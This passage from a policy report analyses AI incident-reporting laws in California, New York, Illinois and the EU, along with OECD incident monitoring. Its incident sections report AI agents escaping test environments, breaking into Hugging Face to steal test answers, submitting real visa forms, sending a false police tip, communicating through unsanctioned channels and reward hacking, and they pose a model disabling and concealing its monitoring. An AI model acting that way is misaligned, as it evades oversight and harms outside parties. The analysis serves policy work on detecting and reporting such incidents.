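
The first reports should therefore cover 2026. They must not contain personal information about users, and the office must post data from them on its website. In April 2026 the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, still described the duty in these terms.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of harm because it counts the times a safeguard worked. If the chatbot in the earlier example never recognised that its user was in danger, it issued no referrals, and the user's hospital stay adds nothing to the total. An operator whose chatbot missed every warning sign would report zero. A high number is just as hard to interpret, since it could mean that many users were in distress, that the detector was sensitive, or that one person saw the same notice fifty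 times. Dividing by the number of users would help a little, but the report may include only the listed items, and the number of users is not one of them.

An earlier draft would have produced more useful numbers. According to another California Legislature analysis, operators would have counted how often they detected suicidal thoughts among users and how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second count comes much closer to measuring failures. The draft also required regular audits by an independent third party. Legislators removed both counts and the audits. The final law still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but not to report how much they find, so this requirement looks like a remnant of the draft.

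Unlike SB 53, SB 243 gives injured people a right to sue. Anyone injured because an operator violated the law can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, and can ask a court to order the operator to comply. The chatbot's user would have to show that the operator broke one of the law's rules, for example by having no protocol, and that this caused the injury. The right to sue puts some pressure on operators to maintain their safeguards but very little to report accurately, because it would be hard for anyone to prove that a missing statistic had injured them, and SB 243 itself sets no fine for failing to file a report.

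### Single events and yearly totals

The two kinds of report suit different government work. SB 53's legislative findings describe prompt reports as a way for authorities to learn of and respond to emerging dangers. If a model has escaped its developer's control and injured someone, an emergency agency needs to know about that particular event while it can still act. Such events should be rare enough for officials to read every report.

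Gomez and colleagues call suicidal conversations with chatbots a standing condition, and so many users are at risk that no state office could look into each case. Individual reports would also contain intimate health information that users never agreed to share. Yearly totals avoid both problems and could in principle show whether things are getting better or worse. But the Office of Suicide Prevention doesn't learn about individual failures, even instructive ones. California could have required totals for routine cases and a separate report for each death or hospital stay, but SB 243 doesn't require the separate reports.

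SB 53 requires reports of bodily injury after a loss of control, but it does not define "loss of control". A lawyer could argue that the term covers a chatbot that encourages self-harm against its developer's instructions, but this stretches it well beyond its usual meaning of a system that people can no longer direct or stop. The argument also fails if the chatbot runs on a model below the law's computing threshold.

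Neither law covers the hiring tool. It isn't a companion chatbot, and unfair rejections don't count as a catastrophe, even if there are a hundred thousand of them. The employer may still be breaking discrimination law, but neither SB 53 nor SB 243 requires anyone to report it to the state. They also don't require reports of a missed tumour, a wrongly refused loan, a fraud that costs its victims $900 million, or psychological harm other than suicide and self-harm, such as when a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions.

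### The argument over SB 53's scope

Critics objected to these omissions from the beginning. CalMatters, a California news organisation, reported complaints that the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation, environmental damage, and AI's potential to perpetuate racism and sexism. SB 53 also does not cover the systems that governments use to score people, which can lead to accusations of fraud or the loss of public services. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost some of its force after lobbying by the technology industry.

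The law's narrowness was partly deliberate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then asked a group of experts for a report (Bommasani and colleagues) that shaped its replacement, SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool. The legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that other models might need more legislation later. The threshold for a catastrophe did become stricter, dropping from more than 100 deaths in an earlier Assembly analysis to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in the final law.

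Supporters argue that a law like SB 53 produces the evidence needed to write better laws later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma in which governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose what they know while the state checks their claims. Brookings, a think tank, similarly argues that disclosure lays the groundwork for future policy. Bommasani told CalMatters that only three of 13 companies in a recent study regularly reported incidents, and that the law's effect would depend heavily on how well the state enforced it.

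SB 53's omission of discrimination and disinformation is not a strong reason to reject it, because a state can cover them in other laws, and an emergency agency would be a strange place to send reports about either. The supporters' argument that reporting will produce evidence has a more serious weakness, because SB 53 requires companies to report almost nothing short of an injury or a disaster. The law does generate other information, such as published safety frameworks and confidential summaries of internal risk, but its reporting threshold is too high for learning from incidents, which is what the supporters want. The Carnegie report itself recommends that California make sure government receives enough information about serious incidents.

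### New York and Illinois shorten the deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul had wanted to replace much of the legislature's bill with language from California's SB 53, including its 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislative leaders conceded much of the rest but won the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief standard. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

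Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The version that the state Senate passed repeats California's four items almost word for word. The 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the signed act, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, confirms the deadline and when it starts.

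| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline runs from | Discovery of the incident | Finding, or reasonably believing, that it occurred | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
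| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |

The change in when the deadline starts may matter more than the change in its length. Suppose that on a Monday morning a developer's engineers find signs in the logs that a frontier model switched off part of its monitoring and concealed this, in a way that indicates a greater risk of catastrophe. They are fairly sure, but need two weeks to rule out a software fault. The developer must report to New York and Illinois by Thursday morning. In California, it could argue that it has not yet "discovered" an incident and that its 15 days will begin only when the engineers finish. Few companies would want to explain why they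 told two states and not the third. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, which would make the deadline 72 hours in practice in California too.

A developer that reports within three days may know little about the cause, and some suspicions will turn out to be wrong. These gaps and errors are tolerable if an agency treats the first report as a warning and asks for follow-up reports, as the AI Office does under the European Code. The main provisions of the three state laws set no comparable schedule.

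New York's act also has an unusual supervisor, a new frontier AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, this office, not the attorney general, will oversee the law and receive developers' safety documents. The attorney general still brings enforcement cases, and IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that private individuals cannot sue under the act. Large developers will pay for the office through assessments, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker.

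Davis Wright Tremaine describes the New York department's rulemaking power as broad. This could turn out to be the most important difference from California, where SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services write regulations on incident reporting mainly to recognise equivalent federal rules. New York's department might be able to define "reasonable belief", or specify how much detail a report must have, without waiting for the legislature. It is less clear whether it could add new kinds of incident.

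Illinois's main addition is a yearly audit of large developers by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists stronger internal channels for whistleblowers and a ban on local AI regulation. In the Senate's version, auditors check whether a company complies with the section on safety frameworks. Each framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could discover that a company doesn't follow its own process for identifying them. However, the duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor would not necessarily check whether the company had reported every incident it was required to report.

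OpenAI had fought earlier bills of this kind but supported the one in Illinois. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), the company saw it as "reverse federalism", meaning that rules adopted by a few big states become the national standard in practice. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, compared the three states in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026). It concluded that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

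New York and Illinois require faster reporting than California does, but they kept California's view of which incidents should be reported. So the hiring tool falls outside all three frontier laws, and the escaped agent is as hard to fit into Illinois's definition as into California's.

### California's plans to report more

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, CalMatters described loss of control as a largely hypothetical problem, but by September 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* that he asked how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as these attacks. He also asked for ways to require AI companies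 to have outside evaluators and an emergency "kill switch", an idea from the bill he had vetoed.

The agencies' recommendations appeared on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Among other things, it proposes:

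- wider reporting of safety incidents
- safety standards set by the state, with independent testing during training, development and deployment
- plans at each company for containing and shutting down its models, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown
- a power to limit AI systems that design their own successors

The main change to reporting would be to drop the requirement of death or injury for at least some losses of control. The escaped agent would then be reportable because it escaped and broke into another company, regardless of the damage it did. Legislators would still have to decide which losses of control are serious enough to report. An agent that enters a stranger's network is an easy case. It is harder to decide about an agent that tries a forbidden command and fails, and companies could see a great many of those attempts.

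If California adopts the shutdown power, it will probably also need to shorten its 15-day reporting deadline to something closer to the 72 hours allowed by the states that copied its law, or less. An agency that learns of a runaway system after 15 days cannot order an emergency shutdown in time, and the existing 24-hour rule applies only to imminent danger of death or serious physical injury.

None of this is law yet. Kuang reports that the recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session, but Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so much of the work may fall to the next governor. SB 53's own update process will not make these changes either, because it does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident". Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and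 "large frontier developer" only.

### The federal threat

The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI and has tried to stop it. A December 2025 executive order put states that do not comply at risk of losing federal broadband money, as Government Technology reported when Hochul signed the RAISE Act. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national standard that would override state AI rules. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, notes that two earlier attempts to override them through legislation had failed, and that the administration singled out the RAISE Act as one of the laws it objected to. By June the press was reporting a possible bargain in which technology companies would support a package of online safety bills in return for some federal protection from state AI laws. R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online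 Safety Bills* (2026) urged the companies to reject it.

The reporting duties have survived so far. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, although it can make the law expensive to keep. As of September 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI framework. If it passes one that overrides state rules, SB 53's own terms provide that it will not apply where federal law pre-empts it. SB 243 could also be affected, depending on how broadly Congress words the override.

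A federal reporting system could also replace the state ones under the states' own laws. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let a developer meet some of its duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. The Illinois Senate's version accepts a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits. In New York, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, a developer that uses this option must send the state office the same reports at the same time. California doesn't require duplicate reports, and its Office of Emergency Services may approve a federal scheme that sends none to the state. California could then learn of a critical safety incident only if the federal government chose to share it.

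## Near misses and the frontier incidents of 2026

Several times in 2026, an AI agent broke out of a developer's tests and attacked another organisation. Lawmakers in Brussels, California, New York and Illinois had written their reporting rules before anyone had heard of such an incident, so these events are a good test of the rules. Nobody appears to have been injured, which makes most of them near misses with respect to the gravest harms.

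### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, used only internally, could carry out cyberattacks. It ran both as agents in a closed environment, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, explains that the agents broke in to cheat on the test by stealing the answers.

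On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI announced five days later that the attack came from its own agents. Alspach's *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. On 26 August, OpenAI published its full findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), alongside a report by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models.

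The findings describe two earlier warnings. In May, agents began communicating with one another through an internal system in ways that OpenAI had not expected. In early July, agents compromised that system and caused an outage. As far as OpenAI's account shows, neither event affected outsiders. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within weeks. OpenAI also found that the safeguards in its public products, which did not cover these tests, would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

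OpenAI at first treated the breach mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that its models had resorted to strategies it did not want in order to solve hard tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. This change matters for incident reporting because a company that classifies an event as a security matter might fix the weakness without ever asking why its model exploited it.

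### How regulators responded

California officials decided that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, argued that Governor Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's stricter earlier bill.

OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" would bring in some near misses. But the proposal protects only third parties' confidential information, so it would probably not have covered OpenAI's own warnings in May and early July.

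In Europe, OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

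Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests in general terms without naming the companies. The requests cover security, outside evaluation, and how providers monitor the use of their models. One question is whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape.

The inquiry was still at the questioning stage in late November. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), dated 30 November, reports no finding or penalty. The Commission can fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover.

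Herbosch and Bastians conclude that OpenAI had to report the breach, while Fischer and Presta are more doubtful because the breach caused none of the four harms in the Act's definition.

Some lawyers also contend that the Act does not apply to the tests at all, because its exemption for research puts testing before release out of the AI Office's reach. If they are right, the exemption would cover the work in which these agents escaped. A regulator could answer that a test is no longer just research once the agent is inside another company's systems. The AI Office could also point out that GPT-5.6 Sol, unlike the other model, was apparently not confined to internal use. The exemption argument matters more than the one about the definition, because it would remove the Act's other duties, such as assessing and reducing risks, as well as the duty to report.

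#### Incidents that OpenAI did not report

OpenAI filed no report on another incident, which independent security researchers revealed in September. They found that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered weakness. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' account. Euractiv also reports that OpenAI did not notify the AI Office when its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum.

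Accounts of the German case conflict. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post on a training firm's blog, says the Commission confirmed a report about it. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable because it is later and the news organisation was questioning the Commission directly. If Euractiv is correct, OpenAI reported its most serious known incident but not two milder ones. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

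That would be a defensible reading of the law, but it leaves the company to decide which of its own failures to report to the AI Office. In the RubyGems case, the company and the researchers disagree about what happened.

### How long disclosure took

Four other incidents became public that autumn:

- An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.
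- Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it.
- An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice version did not load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in this way.
- Another Anthropic test ended with a model sending a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

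The dates in the table come from Willison, from Fischer and Presta, and from Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). "No date" means none of these accounts gives one.

| Incident | Occurred | Developer detected it | Affected party learned of it | Developer told a government | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July | By 21 July | By 16 July, through its own investigation | EU AI Office, no date | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
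| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | No date | A month before telling Australia | With the government's notice | A month after detection | By 23 September |
| Three companies (Google) | No date | No date | No date | No date | After nearly two months, when a newspaper asked |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | No date | With the government's notice | No date | October |
| Police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October | Early October, to the police | By 9 October |

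The police and the Australian government both waited a long time, but for different reasons. In Philadelphia, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew that anything had happened. The police complained that the company took about two months to detect and report the tip. Better monitoring could have saved far more time than a 72-hour deadline, which would have made little difference because it would have started only when Anthropic found out in late September.

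OpenAI, by contrast, knew about the Medicare breach and waited a month to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Rules that set short deadlines and accept incomplete first reports are meant to prevent this kind of delay. However, the deadlines in the American state laws would not have helped Australia directly, because companies report to state agencies and not to the victim.

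The Gemini case also raises the question of who should report. The developer, the outside laboratory and the three companies could each have known part of what happened, and each could reasonably have expected someone else to report it. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work. That division will also need to include outside testers.

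The visa applications show why a quick report can be useful even when the first event does no damage. None of the applications was processed, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised. But the model submitted applications in both May and August. If Anthropic had noticed the first ones promptly, it might have prevented the rest.

### The White House and the federal guidance

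The White House responded quickly to the disclosures about Anthropic's models. In early October its new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

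The demand used the word "must", although Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. It also did not define "immediately" or specify whether the demand covers an agent that never leaves its developer's systems.

Three federal agencies published more careful definitions in the same month. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a "control incident" is an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has set. Those limits can be explicit or implicit. Their purpose is to define the agent's task or to keep humans in charge. The event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. (The agencies call advanced AI "super intelligence", so the full term is "SI control incident".)

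"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident. The visa applications fit the definition well, even though nobody hacked anything. The agencies explain that a control incident originates with an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or information, and the Hugging Face breach met both descriptions.

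A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". It is one step further from harm than an ordinary near miss, because the agencies count the loss of control itself as an incident. If an agent escapes but damages nothing, its escape is a near miss in ordinary safety language but an incident under the agencies' definition.

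The definitions classify the events at OpenAI quite differently from the binding laws.

| Event | California's SB 53 | EU Act and Code of Practice | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: agents communicate in unexpected ways | Probably not reportable | Probably no report, but the company should track near misses | At least a near miss |
| Early July: agents cause an internal outage | Probably not reportable | Possibly a cybersecurity breach, if serious enough | Control incident |
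| July: agents break into Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to state officials | Fits the Code's cybersecurity class; disputed under the Act | Control incident |

The entry for near misses in Europe reflects a part of the Code that Hennis highlights. The Act never mentions near misses, but the Code's signatories must consider them when identifying risks. If near misses give them reason to think the risks are no longer acceptable, signatories must also reassess their safety framework. They therefore need to collect information about near misses.

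#### What the agencies advise companies to do

The guidance contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision. Under the three reporting practices, companies should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly. Hoefer writes that the guidance sets up channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

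Other practices would make the reports more useful. Companies should decide in advance what counts as an incident or near miss, and give outsiders a way to report one to them. After an incident, they should preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause, and strengthen their controls before letting the agents resume work. The state laws omit much of this.

Companies can ignore all of the guidance. The agencies also leave severity scoring to future work, so "significant" has no agreed meaning yet. The guidance is of little use for the hiring tool or the companion chatbot, since both can do serious harm while staying within the limits their operators set.

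### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from a think tank on AI governance, starts from how the recent incidents came to light. The public learned of them from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own disclosures, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The brief recommends that policymakers:

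1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to whoever runs it
5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. encourage early and candid reports by testing safe harbours, which protect companies from some penalties
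7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and make sure that lessons reach the rest of the industry

The Hugging Face breach supports most of this list. Hugging Face could not tell whose agent had attacked it, which is the attribution problem. METR was able to investigate because OpenAI agreed, and GovAI points out that such voluntary investigations have left important questions unanswered. An independent investigator also needs logs, so the third recommendation depends on the fifth.

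The last recommendation may be the most neglected. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. Other developers could have used OpenAI's experience from May to check their own tests, but neither the EU nor the states require a company to share lessons with its competitors. It is impossible to know whether a warning would have prevented anything; OpenAI had full information about its own early incidents and still did not prevent the next one.

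The recommendations also vary in difficulty. A government could require companies to keep certain logs without defining an incident. Mandatory near-miss reporting is harder because someone has to define a near miss.

### Should companies have to report near misses?

Hoefer argues that a collection of near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once. Such a collection could also show which safeguards stop a problem before it becomes serious.

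The events of 2026 suggest an argument for making the reports compulsory: voluntary reporting is least reliable for the events that give the earliest warning. If an agent breaks into another company, the victim may notice and go public, as Hugging Face did. But when an agent disrupts only its developer's internal systems, there is no outside witness, so the government might never learn of it unless the developer reports it or an employee speaks out.

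There are three serious objections.

#### Vague triggers

A duty to report needs a definition of a reportable incident that a company can apply in the middle of an emergency. According to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, which includes a proposal for AI incidents that threaten national security, the government misses threats if the definition is too narrow, a definition that is too wide creates unnecessary work, and one that is too complicated makes the company lose time deciding whether the event qualifies.

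The federal definition of a near miss would be hard to enforce as it stands, because almost any failed attempt to get around a restriction could present a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of a successful one. The three agencies tell companies to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Two honest companies could apply the definition to the same logs and report very different numbers of near misses.

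A trigger based on observable facts would be easier to apply. For example, a law could require a report whenever an agent:

- acts on a system outside the one its operator assigned to it
- disables or evades monitoring
- opens a channel of communication that its operator did not allow

The early July outage would probably qualify, along with the visa forms, the police tip and perhaps the messages in May. An agent's failed attempt to run a forbidden command would not. Such a list would miss some new kinds of failure, so the agency would need the power to update it. But a company would find it much harder to dispute that its agent had left the test environment than to dispute that the risk had been foreseeable.

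#### Too many reports

Near misses at AI companies may far outnumber incidents that cause harm, as they can in other industries. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluation. In reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in a task to score well without doing what its developers wanted. If developers had to report every instance, a single one of them could overwhelm a small agency.

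This is a good reason to reject a duty to report every near miss, but a weaker reason to reject a narrower duty. There are a handful of frontier developers, and California's agencies wrote about dozens of recent escapes. An agency with a few trained staff could read that many reports. It would still have to decide which to investigate first, and Ziosi counts this among the design choices California must make early.

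Companies could share routine near misses outside formal reports. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, separates formal reports to a government body from the continuous exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments. A failed attempt to get around a restriction belongs in that exchange, or in a periodic total, unless it reveals something new. But companies would again decide what to volunteer, so mandatory reporting has to cover the most important near misses.

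#### Legal exposure

A candid near-miss report is a written record of what failed and when the company knew. Hoefer warns that such a record could be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Suppose a developer reports a model's escape inside its own network in May, and the same model attacks another company in July. The victim's lawyers could use the May report to argue that the developer knew of the danger and carried on.

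Existing law adds to this concern. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an agent acts by itself. Companies have therefore borne little legal responsibility for breakouts so far. They may fear that their reports will supply the missing evidence of what they knew, although knowing about a risk is not the same as intending an attack. The European Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing helps only a little, because a report can still be useful evidence.

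Companies could respond by writing as little as possible or by not looking for incidents. All the current reporting deadlines start when the company discovers an incident, becomes aware of it or has reason to believe it has happened. A developer that searches its old logs thoroughly will find more to report than one that doesn't, and will look worse for it. Anthropic found the false police tip about two months late and received criticism for the delay, but a company with weaker monitoring might never have found it.

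For this reason, a near-miss duty on its own could make detection worse. Lawmakers would need to combine it with a duty to monitor agents and keep logs, so that developers do not benefit from failing to notice incidents. They could also protect prompt and candid reports from some penalties, as GovAI recommends. That protection need not cover liability for the harm itself. If an agent damages another company's systems, the victim should still be able to sue, and reporting the incident afterward should not reduce the developer's liability.

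## The OECD monitor, its reporting framework and public incident databases

Reports filed under the European and American laws mostly stay with the authorities that receive them. Public information about AI incidents comes largely from databases built from news stories. One of the largest is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is updated automatically every day. The OECD also designed a standard form for incident reports, so that governments can describe very different events in the same terms.

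### How the monitor turns news into records

The process begins with Event Registry, a news service that handles over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The OECD's software takes the events tagged with AI concepts, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars. According to the OECD, language models from OpenAI then do most of the work:

1. A small model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
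2. The same models classify the individual articles. If the articles disagree, the most common label wins, so an "incident" becomes a hazard if two of its three articles point that way.
3. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and adds labels such as the type of harm, the country and the people affected. It works from three articles by prominent outlets.
4. The software finds the ten existing records most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with it. If none does, the event gets its own record.

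All three models are old by the standards of late 2026.

The software collects articles for only four days after an event. Later articles are likely to end up in a separate record, so a developing story can turn into several. The breach of Hugging Face has at least three:

- 20 July: the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) covers the attack without naming OpenAI.
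- 21 July: the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) covers OpenAI's admission.
- 28 July: the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) adds four more platforms.

Counting records would give three breaches instead of one. The labels can also be doubtful. The OECD record of 21 July lists the breach as a disruption of critical infrastructure, although Hugging Face does not provide an essential service such as electricity or hospital care.

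In late November 2026, the front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 19,438 incidents and hazards. The OECD had listed about 15,355 six months earlier. That is an increase of roughly 22 records a day, between the two daily averages of 10 and 30 that the OECD gives in its description of its method.

Many of these records do not describe harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so more than a third were hazards. Some hazards are only forecasts or warnings. In November, the OECD monitor's newest hazards included a bank's prediction that AI could displace up to 24 million jobs and a speech by the Pope about AI in warfare.

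Some incidents are also misclassified. In May, the OECD monitor listed a Brazilian safety system as an "AI incident" because it had reduced motorcycle accidents. The model's written explanation was that the system had directly affected people's health, which is true, but the effect was beneficial. By November, the explanations mentioned a category for beneficial uses, where this case would fit. The OECD had also begun to call the monitor a "media discourse monitor", which is a more accurate description.

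### Why a share of coverage is not a rate of harm

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's records into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of the coverage over time, some take up a shrinking share, and others come and go.

A theme's share of coverage depends on how much coverage other themes receive. Suppose journalists report 100 cases of biased hiring tools in each of two years, while the deepfake cases they report rise from 400 to 900. Hiring falls from 20% of the coverage to 10%, although nothing has improved for job applicants. The monitor's front page states that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news. That share can also fall while harm increases, because product launches and stock offerings add to AI news.

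Raw counts are no better because, as Mengesha and colleagues explain, they mix up three things: how readily people report a harm, how many people are exposed to it, and how often exposure leads to harm. They tried to separate these for American users who turn to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They defined the harm as a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

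| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought this support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations that went badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The number of records rose almost tenfold, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by only about two thirds. Use tripled, so the share of these conversations that were harmful fell from about 60% to a third. Chatbots may therefore have become safer per conversation while harming more people in total.

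The estimates are rough because they assume that OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT hold for every other chatbot, including companion products that teenagers use heavily. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated only a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen. But even if the estimates were far off, the raw count would still be unreliable, since 77 records contained only three individual cases.

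### The common reporting framework

News stories leave out much of what an investigator needs, so the OECD also designed a form that anyone could fill in. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) starts from 88 possible criteria collected from four sources: the monitor, the AI Incident Database, an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, and an OECD portal for product recalls. It keeps ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and adds 19 to fill gaps. The resulting 29 criteria, only seven of them mandatory, fall into eight groups.

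| Group | Criteria | Mandatory | Examples of optional criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 9 | Title; description; how the AI system is related to the incident; submitter; supporting material | Date; country; name of the system; developer or deployer |
| Harm details | 4 | Severity; type of harm | Number of deaths, injuries or people affected |
| People and planet | 3 | None | Groups affected; impact on human rights |
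| Economic context | 4 | None | Industry; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 1 | None | Link to the training data |
| AI model | 3 | None | Link to the model; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output | 2 | None | The system's task; its level of autonomy |
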